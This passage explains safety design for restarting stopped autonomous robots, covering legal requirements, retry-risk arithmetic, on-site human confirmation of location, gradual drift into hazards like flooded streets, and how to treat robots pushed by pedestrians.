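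EU machinery law generally requires a deliberate human action to restart a stopped machine, though it lets automatic machines restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would let a robot resume only once the problem is over and someone with authority has renewed its permission to operate. It also recommends limiting automatic retries. For example, if a displaced robot's position check accepts a wrong position in 2% of attempts and finds no match in the rest, three independent attempts carry a 6% risk of a wrong restart. With one attempt every ten seconds, the risk reaches 64% after 50 attempts, or about eight minutes.

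The person who confirms the robot's location should be standing next to it, because a supervisor looking at a camera picture can confuse two identical corridors just as the software can. One safeguard is to have staff scan a code on the wall that identifies the floor and the spot, and let the robot start only if its own laser scan also fits that position.

Repeated restarts can also take a robot into danger in small steps. If it stops at the edge of a puddle and random sensor errors clear the alarm, it may drive 50 cm before the alarm returns. Ten such restarts would put it 5 m into the water. Requiring a minute of normal readings before each restart would prevent most of this. The taxi that pulled over more than ten times in San Francisco must have restarted almost as often, and each time it came to another flooded street.

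If a person had to confirm a robot's location after every disturbance, many pavement robots would be left stranded. Rojas cites researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots and counted seven pedestrians pushing a stuck one. If the wheel sensors recorded the push and an independent position check matches, the robot can reasonably carry on. If somebody lifted it, or moved it while it was switched off, it should stay where it is until a person confirms its location.
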